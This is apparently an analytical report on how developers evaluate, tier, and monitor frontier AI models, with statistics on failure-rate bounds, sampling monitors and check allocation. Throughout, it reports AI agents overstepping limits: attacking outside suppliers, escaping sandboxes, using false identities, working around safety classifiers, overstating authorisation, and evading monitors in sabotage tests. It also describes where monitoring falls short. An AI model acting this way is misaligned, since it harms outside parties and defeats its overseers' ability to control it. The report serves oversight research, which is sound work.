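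(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n.

If a version completes 300 test runs without a failure, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 1 percent. A version that fails on average once in 10,000 runs would pass that test 97 percent of the time, and would then fail about 100 times in a million runs.

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance that a version failing once in 10,000 runs passes |
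|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 97% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 74% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 5% |

Continuity is attractive because few developers can do 30,000 careful runs for each release. Anthropic does not quantify its argument, but a rough calculation shows how much continuity could lower the bound. Suppose the old version had 30,000 clean runs and the new one has 300. If the developer counts each old run as a tenth of a new one, the total is equivalent to 3,300 new runs, and the bound falls from 1 percent to about 0.09 percent. If it counts each as a hundredth, the bound is 0.5 percent. The result depends almost entirely on the discount, and the 300 new runs are too few to show which discount is right.

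The bound also applies only to the kinds of task in the test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), AISI's follow-up to the July incident, used 100 different simulated scenarios to measure how common such behaviour was.

### Capability and propensity

Capability is what a model can do, which limits how much damage it could cause. Propensity is how likely the model is to act without authorisation when it has the chance. Trustworthiness depends mainly on propensity, although an incompetent model may also break rules by mistake. A developer deciding where to place a model has to consider both capability and propensity.

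Anthropic's risk update separates how likely a model is to attempt a harmful action from how likely the attempt is to succeed, since harm requires both. Anthropic called Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had released, yet judged the overall risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". These judgments are consistent because risk can rise even when a model is less likely to attempt harm, if its attempts are more likely to succeed.

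| | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful attempts per million tasks | 100 | 50 |
| Share of attempts that succeed | 5% | 60% |
| Successful attempts per million tasks | 5 | 30 |

The newer version is half as likely to attempt harm but causes six times as much harm. The difference would be greater if each successful attempt also did more damage.

Version labels are a fairly good guide to capability. AISI's hardest simulated network, Zero Energy, has no planted route for an attacker to find. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Eleven successes in eleven runs imply, with 95 percent confidence, that GPT-6 Astra's true success rate is above about 76 percent. A dozen runs can therefore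 reveal a large difference in capability, but they would reveal almost nothing about a rare fault.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several reasons not to treat the result as a forecast for real companies. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. These conditions made success easier, but if Sol faced them too, they do not explain why it failed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also reports a large gap between the two models. On the easier tasks in a set of realistic hacking challenges, Sol's success rate was 14 percent and Astra's was 63 percent.

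Propensity has followed version numbers less closely. AISI also measured how often models cheated in cyber tests by using shortcuts, workarounds or prohibited actions. The Decoder reports rates of 14.1 percent for GPT-5.4, 11.4 percent for GPT-5.5 and 12.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs, so its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11 to 17 percent, a range that includes the other two figures. These three releases give no good evidence that newer OpenAI models cheat more or less.

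Greater capability can raise or lower a model's propensity to break rules. A stronger model can solve more tasks by the permitted route, so it has less reason to break the rules. But it can also find more ways around a restriction. Anthropic observed that Mythos Preview, like Opus 4.6, sometimes used concerning methods to get past obstacles, and its greater skill made it better at doing so.

OpenAI assigned Astra to its Critical level of cyber capability based on what the model could do. OpenAI requires safeguards at that level against both malicious users and unauthorised action by the model. A high capability level is a good reason for such precautions, including closer monitoring, but it is not evidence that the model will misbehave.

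### The July incident

AISI discovered the July incident while comparing two simulated networks. It had run seven models a total of 122 times for the comparison, after switching off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block dangerous activity. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to win approval for it. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

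| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models combined | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 took unauthorised action in 21 percent of its runs and Sol in 3 percent. If the runs were independent, two models with the same propensity would show a gap this large by chance only about 2 percent of the time. These runs were not independent, because most of the actions came from one sustained effort by a Mythos 5 agent, and later agents found and reused accounts and material that an earlier one had left. One agent's decision may therefore have raised the count for several runs.

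The task was also faulty in some runs, because its instructions led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it could succeed only by going beyond the intended scope. If Mythos 5 had more of these runs than Sol, the fault would explain part of the difference between them. The fault can't explain every case, since AISI saw the same behaviour in some runs where the agent had what it needed to succeed legitimately.

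The other five models were not necessarily safer. They averaged about nine runs each, and nine clean runs leave an upper bound of 28 percent on the true rate, which is higher than the rate AISI observed for Mythos 5.

The agents' permissions were also somewhat unclear. OpenAI notes that the instructions named the networks agents could attack and several systems they could not. AISI had opened the internet so that agents could download tools, but had not specifically told them to use it only for that. A person in that position would surely know not to deceive strangers. For less extreme actions, however, a count of violations depends partly on how clearly someone defined what was allowed.

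Mythos Preview had the lowest cheating rate of the five models in AISI's earlier study, at 7.8 percent. A developer that expected a similar rate from Mythos 5 would have found its July result much worse than expected. The two tests differed too much to prove that the later model was worse, but the first result was plainly a poor guide to the second.

### Two verdicts on GPT-6 Astra

After these incidents, AISI built a simulation to test safely for the same behaviour. It gave each model a difficult cyber challenge and recorded whether the model attacked outside software suppliers unrelated to the challenge. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Astra completed such an attack in 29.2 percent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 percent and GPT-5.5 in none. AISI had again switched off Astra's cyber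 classifiers.

The article gives percentages but not the number of runs. If each model had 48 runs, the smallest equal number that could produce both percentages, Astra would have completed 14 attacks and Sol 3. Astra's true rate could then plausibly be between 18 and 43 percent and Sol's between 2 and 17 percent, so the difference would probably be real. GPT-5.5 had no completed attacks, but its true rate could still be as high as 6 percent, so the result would not establish that it was safer than Sol.

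The number of attacks a model completes also depends on both its propensity to attack and its capability. Sol might have tried as often as Astra and failed more often. But *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), AISI's own report, finds that Astra had a higher overall rate of unsanctioned actions than either older model, so greater skill probably doesn't explain the whole difference. Astra still completed some attacks after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope.

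Astra often asked for permission first, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. An automatic reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Some of these attacks might not have happened in a deployment where a person answered the requests and refused. AISI regards awareness of the simulation as the main limitation of its results, because Astra may have acted more freely when it suspected that nothing was real.

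OpenAI came to the opposite conclusion. In its system card for Astra, it calls the model better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope, based partly on more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks of the kind its own staff assign. In another OpenAI result, quoted in Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 percent of the time and Astra 0 percent. Socket objects that the launch announcement left out the unfavourable independent findings, although the system card included them.

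OpenAI has a commercial interest in the more flattering result, but both results could be correct. AISI set very hard security challenges, and it suspects, based on the July incident, that nearly impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules. Most internal coding tasks don't create that pressure. Astra may well be safer than Sol for routine coding and more dangerous when it is stuck on a hard cyber task. If so, no single ranking of the two versions would be right for both kinds of work.

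### One name, several systems

The pilot sabotage report contains an even sharper reversal, between Sonnet 3.7 and the newer Opus 4. In a test called SHADE-Arena, a model had to complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task without arousing a monitor's suspicion. When the monitor could read the models' extended reasoning, Sonnet 3.7 succeeded in 11 percent of attempts and Opus 4 in none, because Opus 4 kept mentioning the side task. When the models had a private scratchpad instead, Sonnet 3.7 succeeded in 16 percent and Opus 4 in 26 percent.

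A version name can also cover models with different training. Anthropic ran some of its tests on a "helpful-only" variant of Opus 4, a kind of model trained to follow instructions without the usual refusals. OpenAI has trained Astra so that the company can make it refuse more requests from users flagged as high-risk. Two customers using the same version may therefore get different answers to the same question.

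Tools and permissions vary as well. The agents in the July incident could reach real people because AISI had given them internet access. The internet was off in the Zero Energy tests, so those runs could not have shown whether either Astra model would attack outsiders. Inside Anthropic, Mythos Preview has no permission to manage access controls. A Mythos Preview agent with that permission would have the same version name but could do much more harm.

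AISI's figure of 29.2 percent therefore describes Astra without its cyber classifiers, in a simulation, on hard security challenges. A customer who uses the released model to edit a website should expect a far lower rate. Likewise, a million uneventful customer sessions with classifiers on would be weak evidence about an Astra agent running without them in a research environment.

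## What an access tier says about an AI system

Developers often turn a model's classifiers on or off depending on who is using it and where. They assign each user or deployment to an access tier, and they can run the same model in several tiers at once. A tier is therefore evidence about the user and the setting. It provides little information about the model's weights but a lot about the AI system, which includes the model's permissions and safeguards.

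### One model under two names

On September 1, 2026, Anthropic released one set of weights as two products. Anyone can use Claude Fable 5.1, while Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and is open only to vetted people and organisations (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2026). At launch, only certain US organisations could get Mythos, according to eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026).

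Fable's cyber safeguards work in two stages. A probe reads the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it works) and flags traffic that looks related to cybersecurity. A separate model then examines the flagged traffic, and the results of both stages determine whether the request is blocked. On most interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers blocked requests instead. In Anthropic's cyber tests, the safeguards intervened so consistently that Fable performed almost the same as Opus 4.8. A customer who tested Fable on such tasks would therefore mostly be testing Opus 4.8.

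Anthropic also ran about 720 simulated scenarios with each product's safeguards in place. Mythos was slightly more willing to help with prohibited cyberattacks, which Anthropic attributes to Mythos's lack of cyber classifiers. Fable scored slightly worse on several other measures because some of its conversations continued with older, less aligned models. The two products had the same weights, so the safeguards explain the differences. But the products differed both in their classifiers and in whether an older model could take over, so simply comparing their scores does not separate those effects.

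Any Claude Enterprise customer can also use Mythos 5.1 without joining the vetted group, through Claude Security, which scans code for vulnerabilities and suggests patches for human review. Anthropic relies on the product to limit what customers can do with the model, so it needs to know less about each of them.

The tier's name also stays the same when the model changes. Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 all belong to the same restricted tier, but they behaved differently in a test reported in Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The test ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment that the model was not supposed to leave. Most of the tasks could not be completed without leaving it. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios, Mythos 5.1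 in 21 percent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent. Mythos 5.2 said more often than earlier Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, so part of its improvement may not carry over to real use.

### From Trusted Access for Cyber to Daybreak

OpenAI began its own tiers for security work in February 2026. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that a request to find vulnerabilities in code could come from the owner who wants to fix it or from an attacker. Safeguards that block such requests therefore also obstruct honest work. OpenAI offered fewer obstacles to individuals who passed an automated identity check, and invited some organisations to use more permissive models. It continued to prohibit data theft, malware and unauthorised testing for everyone.

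In April, OpenAI added more tiers and GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version fine-tuned to refuse less and to analyse compiled programs without their source code. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how the answers to two requests differed across three levels of access. When a user asked for a working demonstration of a published vulnerability, ordinary GPT-5.5 refused, while GPT-5.5 with trusted access wrote and tested one. When the user asked the model to run it against a live target, GPT-5.5 with trusted access offered only defensive help, while GPT-5.5-Cyber carried out the attack on a test service.

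OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber as a separate model that was more permissive, without aiming for much greater capability. Users who moved from default to trusted access kept the same model, and classifiers blocked them less often, but those who moved on to GPT-5.5-Cyber also changed models. OpenAI's top tier therefore differs from Anthropic's, where Mythos and Fable share the same weights.

The programme is now part of Daybreak, OpenAI's cybersecurity suite, and has two tiers above the standard one. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware and checking patches. Daybreak Red adds advanced security assessments and controlled research into vulnerabilities. OpenAI sets the safeguards by model as well as by tier:

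| Model | Standard | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and earlier general models | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the user's organisation has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
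| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

Daybreak is off by default, even after approval. An administrator must enable it for chosen users or projects, and it must also be on for the request itself. One approved analyst may therefore run two sessions under different safeguards. To interpret those sessions later, a developer needs a record of the setting for each request, since it can't be determined from the account's tier.

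Applicants may have to describe their organisation, its security capabilities and the work they plan to do. OpenAI considers their identity, the risks, the intended use and how much they could strengthen cybersecurity more widely. The last criterion measures usefulness, so a researcher with few clients could be just as honest as a large security company and still do worse on it.

OpenAI requires individuals to have a paid plan, pass an identity check and protect their account with at least one hardware security key. The key holds a secret that nobody can copy to another device, so a stolen password is not enough to access the account. A user who removes their last qualifying key can lose approval and must then repeat the identity check. Organisations go through a separate process and, for GPT-6 Cyber, must also send requests from network addresses that OpenAI has approved. Nobody may resell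 Daybreak access or build it into a product for customers, since OpenAI would then have verified one party while another used the model.

### Why developers want to keep the data

Under arrangements with many business customers, the developer keeps no prompts or answers after processing a request. These customers may handle medical records or confidential legal material. Automatic filters can still check each request as it arrives, but the developer cannot compare it with the customer's earlier requests.

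Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, then asks in another about remote access or which security tools can detect it. Each question might be ordinary research, but together they may point to an attack.

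Suppose, for illustration, that one customer in 10,000 is preparing an attack, and that an attacker is three times as likely as an ordinary researcher to send each of eight requests. One request raises the probability that the customer is an attacker to only about 0.03 percent. If the requests are independent pieces of evidence, all eight raise it to about 40 percent, because they multiply the odds by 3⁸, or 6,561. In practice a researcher's questions on one project are related, so the real increase would be smaller.

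OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (April 2026) warns that the company might limit access to its permissive models for customers whose data it does not retain. It adds that the concern is greater when customers use a model through another company's platform, where OpenAI may know less about the user, the environment and the purpose of a request.

Anthropic requires customers who use its strongest models to let it keep their prompts and answers for at least 30 days, including on other companies' clouds. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists Fable and Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2 as subject to this rule. In a passage from its risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic said it expected the rule to be unpopular and to put its business at risk. It has since temporarily let eligible customers use the Fable models without retention, but not Mythos.

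Both companies are now trying to monitor data they cannot read. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for patterns across a customer's requests. The customer stores the data, or holds the encryption keys if OpenAI stores it. OpenAI's staff learn only the category and severity of an alert. Organisations that want GPT-6 Cyber without data retention must now set up Private Safety Processing. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* proposes a similar system, which sends alerts to the customer's security team and requires no human review by Anthropic.

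These systems could detect an attack spread over several weeks, but they give the developer weaker evidence about the customer. Unless the customer chooses to share the conversation, OpenAI cannot read it to check whether an alert was false. If the person misusing the model works on the customer's security team, an alert to that team may reach that person.

### Why incident counts don't compare tiers

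A developer might compare the number of incidents in each tier to check whether its vetting works. The count depends on what users ask for, what the safeguards let through and what the developer can see afterwards. Moving a user to a higher tier changes the safeguards and often the monitoring.

In the following invented example, vetting works well, so users in the trusted tier make a quarter as many harmful requests as users in the standard tier.

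| Per million requests | Standard tier | Trusted tier, data retained | Trusted tier, no retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 100 | 25 | 25 |
| Share that safeguards let through | 10% | 80% | 80% |
| Harmful answers | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Share that the developer detects | 50% | 90% | 10% |
| Recorded incidents | 5 | 18 | 2 |

With retention, the trusted tier has more than three times as many recorded incidents as the standard tier, although its users are better behaved. Without retention, it has fewer than half as many as the standard tier, although twice as much harm gets through. The developer could not tell from either count how trustworthy the users are, and the model is the same in all three columns.

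Counting blocked requests as well as successful ones would help, but the number of blocks depends on the classifier. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 produced about 55 percent fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing. Anthropic had made the safeguards more precise, so the drop is not evidence that users had become more honest. Verified security workers also send more requests that look dangerous as part of their job.

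A developer can measure the effect of the safeguards by running the same model on the same tasks and changing one safeguard at a time. To learn about the users, it could have reviewers apply the same standard to a random sample of requests from each tier, including blocked requests. It can't do this where it keeps no data.

### Credentials for AI agents

Verifying a person doesn't determine what that person's agents are allowed to do. An analyst might start forty agents that each use code repositories and cloud services. If they all use the analyst's login, those services can't distinguish the agents from the analyst or from one another.

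*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending OAuth and OpenID Connect, the protocols behind many "sign in with" buttons. The extension would use one digital token to identify the user, another to identify the agent, and a third to record what the user has allowed the agent to do. A February 2026 concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, considers how organisations could apply existing identity standards to agents.

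Suppose the analyst authorises one agent to read a repository and propose changes to it until six o'clock. When the agent makes a request, the service hosting the repository checks that the credential is genuine, hasn't expired and covers the action. The service blocks any attempt to delete the repository. If the agent proposes a bad change, people can use the log to find out whose agent it was.

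Such a check is most useful if the service verifies the credential itself instead of relying on the agent's account of what it is authorised to do. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted unverifiable claims of authorisation more readily than Claude Opus 5 did. Anthropic's internal monitoring also caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes after overstating what the user had authorised. These and other rare cases made up less than 0.01 percent of monitored completions.

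A valid credential is not evidence that an agent will behave well within its permissions. An agent that follows malicious instructions hidden in a web page still carries its operator's genuine credential. The agent that deleted so many jobs on Anthropic's cluster might have been stopped by a credential limited to its own jobs, but a credential for the whole cluster would have stayed valid throughout. A credential also doesn't prove which model is running under the agent's name. Establishing that requires a test or proof of the model itself.

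### The case for verification, and who gets in

Developers argue that verifying users is better than refusing everyone. A blanket refusal also stops the people who would repair the software, while an attacker may turn to another model. OpenAI expected many cyber-capable models to become widely available, including some with open weights, and wanted defenders to benefit first. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, told Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's results in finding vulnerabilities in Firefox. He works closely with Anthropic, so this isn't independent evidence, but it gives an idea of what defenders could lose without access.

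Better classifiers can also block fewer honest users without requiring anyone to verify their identity. Fable 5.1 lets all users look for vulnerabilities in source code but not in compiled programs, because Anthropic considers searching compiled programs more typical of attackers. The type of request serves as a proxy for intent. This rule still blocks some honest researchers, for whom verification remains useful.

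OpenAI's early case for verification was partly about fairness. Fouad Matin, a cyber researcher at OpenAI, says in Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. At the time, Anthropic was giving Mythos Preview to only about 40 organisations. OpenAI promised clear, objective criteria and access for legitimate defenders "large and small".

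Daybreak only partly fulfils that promise. OpenAI does not accept individual applications for Red, although a few individuals have it as an exception. An independent researcher with Blue therefore gets the same safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra as someone OpenAI has never verified. The rule has a security reason, since a company can restrict its network addresses and supervise its staff. But it also favours established organisations, whose size does not prove they are honest. Whether such exclusions are justified depends on more than their effect on risk.

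Verification can also fail. OpenAI removed access from some individual Blue accounts after it corrected a technical fault in its verification process, and asked their owners to reapply. Anthropic reports attempted misuse by attackers who stole or misappropriated its business customers' credentials. A hardware key makes it much harder to steal an account by phishing, but it doesn't stop a dishonest employee, and a thief can copy the separate key that a program uses to call a model. Even if the original identity check was correct, someone else may now be using the account. Since a thief gains most from an account with few restrictions, a developer has reason to keep monitoring verified users closely, even if they are more honest on average.

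## How a limited monitoring budget is divided

Anthropic uses automatic monitors to check everything that some of its internal agents write. For other internal traffic, they check only a sample, which can be as small as one item in 5,000. Most of this monitoring is offline, meaning it happens after the agent has acted. *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi's blog commentary on the document Anthropic published in August 2026, quotes the company's description in condensed form.

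One monitor runs on Claude Opus 4.6 and reads only the agents' output. The other runs on the newer Opus 4.8 and also reads the agents' prompts, which contain the instructions and other material they were working from.

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Sampling rate |
|---|---|---|
| Output with extended thinking, from the most common agent harnesses | Output | 100% |
| Other output with extended thinking and signs of tool use | Output | 5% |
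| Tool calls that might have a serious effect, from the most common coding harnesses | Prompts and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompts and output | 0.2% |
| All traffic | Prompts and output | A further 0.02%, not consistently |

These rates depend on the harness, on whether the agent uses tools and on how much a tool call might affect. They also depend on earlier evidence, because Anthropic sends everything the first monitor flags to the second. None of the categories is based on the model's version. Two sessions running on the same weights can get very different scrutiny if only one of them edits important code.

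Extended thinking is the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Its presence indicates how much information the output could give a monitor, not how risky the work is. Common harnesses may get high monitoring rates partly for convenience, since connecting a monitor to one of them covers a lot of traffic.

The monitors look for deception of the user, deliberate sabotage of a task, attempts to weaken Anthropic's security and attempts to make agents harder to observe. thezvi would add anything the monitor can't explain, arguing that the most useful discoveries often start with something odd.

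The published rates are probably out of date. On August 31, Anthropic announced that it had extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents, but it didn't give new rates. It also acknowledged that its monitoring had neglected evaluations, especially those run by outside organisations. It had monitored some high-risk evaluations live, but had generally reviewed only a sample of the transcripts afterwards. The website ai.rud.is claims that the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its risk rating all fell in the traffic sampled at 0.2 percent. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm this, and places the incidents in outside evaluators' environments.

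### OpenAI's rules after the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's coverage depends more on the model. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI evaluation escaped their sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the changes that followed to the break-in and to Astra's possible Critical cyber capability. OpenAI also stated that Astra was not involved in the break-in, so the extra precautions for Astra were based only on its capability.

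According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, OpenAI now monitors all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol. After August 7, it extended this to every use of Astra that involves tools. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring takes 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored.

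OpenAI keeps the cost down by starting with a cheap check. Small classifiers examine the model's internal activations at every token (roughly a word or part of a word) that it produces, and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. NDTV Profit describes a later version of this system, which OpenAI published on October 29. It has four layers:

| Layer | What it does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Classifiers screen the model's internal activity and accept many false alarms in order to miss little |
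| 1 | A model reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use |
| 2 | An investigating agent reconstructs events and can run code to examine the evidence |
| 3 | For sensitive work, an investigator compares the agent's record with network logs and other outside evidence, then decides whether to alert a person |

OpenAI also sends layer 1 a random 5 percent of the activity that passes layer 0. Frontier reinforcement learning and internal use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, skip layer 0 and go straight to the more expensive review.

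The random sample can take more reviewing than the flagged cases. Suppose layer 0 flags 2 percent of a million agent steps. Layer 1 then reviews those 20,000 steps and another 49,000 drawn at random from the 980,000 that passed. This is only about 7 percent of all steps, but more than two thirds of the steps reviewed come from the random sample.

Human attention is the scarcest resource. Anthropic's researchers read about 50 agent histories a week, and OpenAI doesn't routinely send flagged cases from outside customers to its own human reviewers. thezvi quotes Anthropic's plan for an "eyes on everything" state, in which it would log all critical AI development and use AI to analyse the logs. If Anthropic achieves this, it will hardly need to sample at the first stage, but it will still have to choose which cases people read.

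### What a sampling rate can detect

Suppose a monitor reviews each action with probability s, independently of the others, and an agent takes k bad actions. The probability that the monitor reviews none of them is (1 − s)ᵏ. The probability that it reviews at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − s)ᵏ

| Sampling rate | Chance of reviewing at least one of 10 bad actions | At least one of 100 | Bad actions needed for an even chance |
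|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 0.2% | 2% | 3,466 |
| 0.2% | 2% | 18% | 347 |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | 14 |
| 25% | 94% | Nearly 100% | 3 |

Reviewing a small sample of actions can catch a repeated violation but will probably miss a single one. If a version takes 10 million actions and breaks a rule once in every 10,000, it breaks the rule about 1,000 times. A monitor that samples 0.2 percent of the actions has an 86 percent chance of reviewing at least one of those violations. But if the same version deletes a database once, the monitor has a one in 500 chance of reviewing that action.

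As thezvi summarises it, Anthropic's case for low risk is partly that a model would have to think about a harmful plan many times before it succeeded once, so the monitors would probably catch it. The formula supports this if the model makes many attempts in traffic that Anthropic samples at a reasonable rate. thezvi doubts that the dangerous attempts would stand out from the lesser misbehaviour that Anthropic already detects and tolerates. If they don't, a monitor might review an attempt without anyone acting on it.

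The formula also assumes that the monitor samples actions independently. If it samples whole sessions instead, it has only one chance to catch a hundred bad actions in the same session. If it samples 5 percent of sessions, the probability of catching any of them is 5 percent, compared with 99 percent if they were spread over a hundred sessions.

Overlap between prompts has the opposite effect. ai.rud.is reports that about half of the text from Anthropic's agent harnesses eventually reaches the monitor that reads prompts, although that monitor's highest sampling rate is 25 percent. This is probably because an agent's later prompts repeat the earlier part of its session. If the monitor doesn't sample the first prompt that contains an action, it may still sample a later one that repeats it. The developer then finds out about the action later than if the first prompt had been sampled.

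Anthropic's evaluations show how easily a sample can miss rare events. According to thezvi, 141,006 evaluation runs included three incidents of hacking real websites, and Anthropic found them only when events at OpenAI prompted it to go back through its records. If each incident took up one run, a random 5 percent sample would have had a 14 percent chance of including at least one, and a 25 percent sample a 58 percent chance. Complete records were more useful here than a moderate sampling rate, because Anthropic could go back through them once it had a reason to.

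A monitor can review a bad action and still miss it. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes how companies test their monitors with synthetic attacks, invented transcripts of an agent doing harm. Later filters can discard transcripts that a monitor has flagged, so the paper criticises Anthropic for reporting how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks but not how often those attacks reach a person. OpenAI has reported that its monitor flags every transcript that employees had flagged independently, but this is weak evidence if employees notice only the obvious cases.

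According to thezvi, Anthropic's August document reports that the later filter cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185 but also discards most of the real attacks in two of the tests. Without such a filter, the researchers who now read 50 histories a week might face thousands.

To allow for these losses, we can replace s in the formula with the probability that a bad action passes through every stage and reaches a person. Suppose the sampling rate is 25 percent, the monitor flags 80 percent of the bad actions it reads, and the filter keeps 40 percent of those. The effective rate is 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.4, or 8 percent. It then takes nine bad actions, instead of three, to have at least an even chance that one reaches a person. A developer might gain more from a better filter than from a higher sampling rate. If the filter kept 80 percent, the effective rate would double without the monitor reading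 anything more.

The delay before monitoring catches a problem also matters, and the Centre's authors want companies to report it. When OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident through its new monitoring system, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox. In the real incident, Hugging Face's systems were breached more than 30 hours after the agents first left. The replay is encouraging, but a live case from September is better evidence, because OpenAI strengthened the system after it knew what the agents in the replayed incident had done. In the September case, a model in training found a way onto the internet, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later.

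### The square-root rule

A developer that divides its checks among AI systems in proportion to suspicion, so that a system nine times as suspect gets nine times as many, may do no better than if it ignored suspicion entirely. William Press showed this for security screening of people, such as airline passengers, in "Strong Profiling Is Not Mathematically Optimal for Discovering Rare Malfeasors" (2009). He did not discuss AI, but the mathematics is the same.

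Suppose exactly one of N systems is an offender. Before any checks, the developer assigns each system i a probability pᵢ of being the offender. For each check, the developer picks system i with probability qᵢ. It keeps no record of earlier checks, so it may pick the same system again. A check on the offender always exposes it.

If system i is the offender, the developer needs 1/qᵢ checks on average to find it, just as it takes six rolls of a die on average to get a six. The average over all the systems that might be the offender is

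expected number of checks = Σ pᵢ/qᵢ

If the developer checks uniformly, every qᵢ is 1/N and the sum is N. If it checks in proportion to suspicion, qᵢ equals pᵢ, so each term in the sum is 1 and the total is again N. Proportional checking finds an offender sooner if it was under high suspicion, but takes so much longer if it was under low suspicion that the average is the same.

Moving a tiny share of the checks, ε, from system i to system j adds about ε × pᵢ/qᵢ² to the expected number of checks and removes about ε × pⱼ/qⱼ². If these two amounts differ, the developer can lower the expected number by moving checks one way or the other. At the minimum, p/q² is therefore the same for every system, so q is proportional to the square root of p, and the expected number of checks is (Σ √pᵢ)².

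Suppose that one of 100 systems is the offender, and that 10 of them are each nine times as likely to be the offender as each of the other 90. Each of the 10 suspect systems then has a 5 percent probability of being the offender, and each of the others has about 0.56 percent, so the offender is equally likely to be in either group. Since the square root of nine is three, each suspect system should get three times as many checks as each of the others.

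| Division of checks | Share for the ten suspects | Average checks if the offender is one of the ten | Average checks if it is one of the ninety | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 10% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Proportional | 50% | 20 | 180 | 100 |
| Square root | 25% | 40 | 120 | 80 |

The square-root rule needs a fifth fewer checks than proportional checking and gives the ten suspects half as much scrutiny. Proportional checking wastes effort on repeated checks of suspect systems that are innocent.

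The result holds even if checks are imperfect. If each check on the offender exposed it only half the time, every figure for the number of checks would double, but the square-root rule would still be the best of the three. The result does depend on other assumptions, some of which fit AI developers poorly.

### Memory, several offenders and wrong suspicions

The least realistic assumption is that the developer forgets which systems it has checked. If it kept a record and its checks were perfect, it would never need to check the same system twice. It should then check the ten suspects first and the rest afterward, which would take 30.5 checks on average in the example. Even checking the systems in random order would take only 50.5 on average. Keeping a record therefore helps more than the square-root rule does.

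Remembering past results also helps when checks are unreliable. Suppose a check of the offender exposes it only 10 percent of the time. Each clean check makes a system a little less suspect, and once each of the ten suspects has passed 21 checks, it is about as likely to be the offender as any of the ninety unchecked systems. The best plan is to check only the ten until then, and afterwards to divide checks about equally among all 100.

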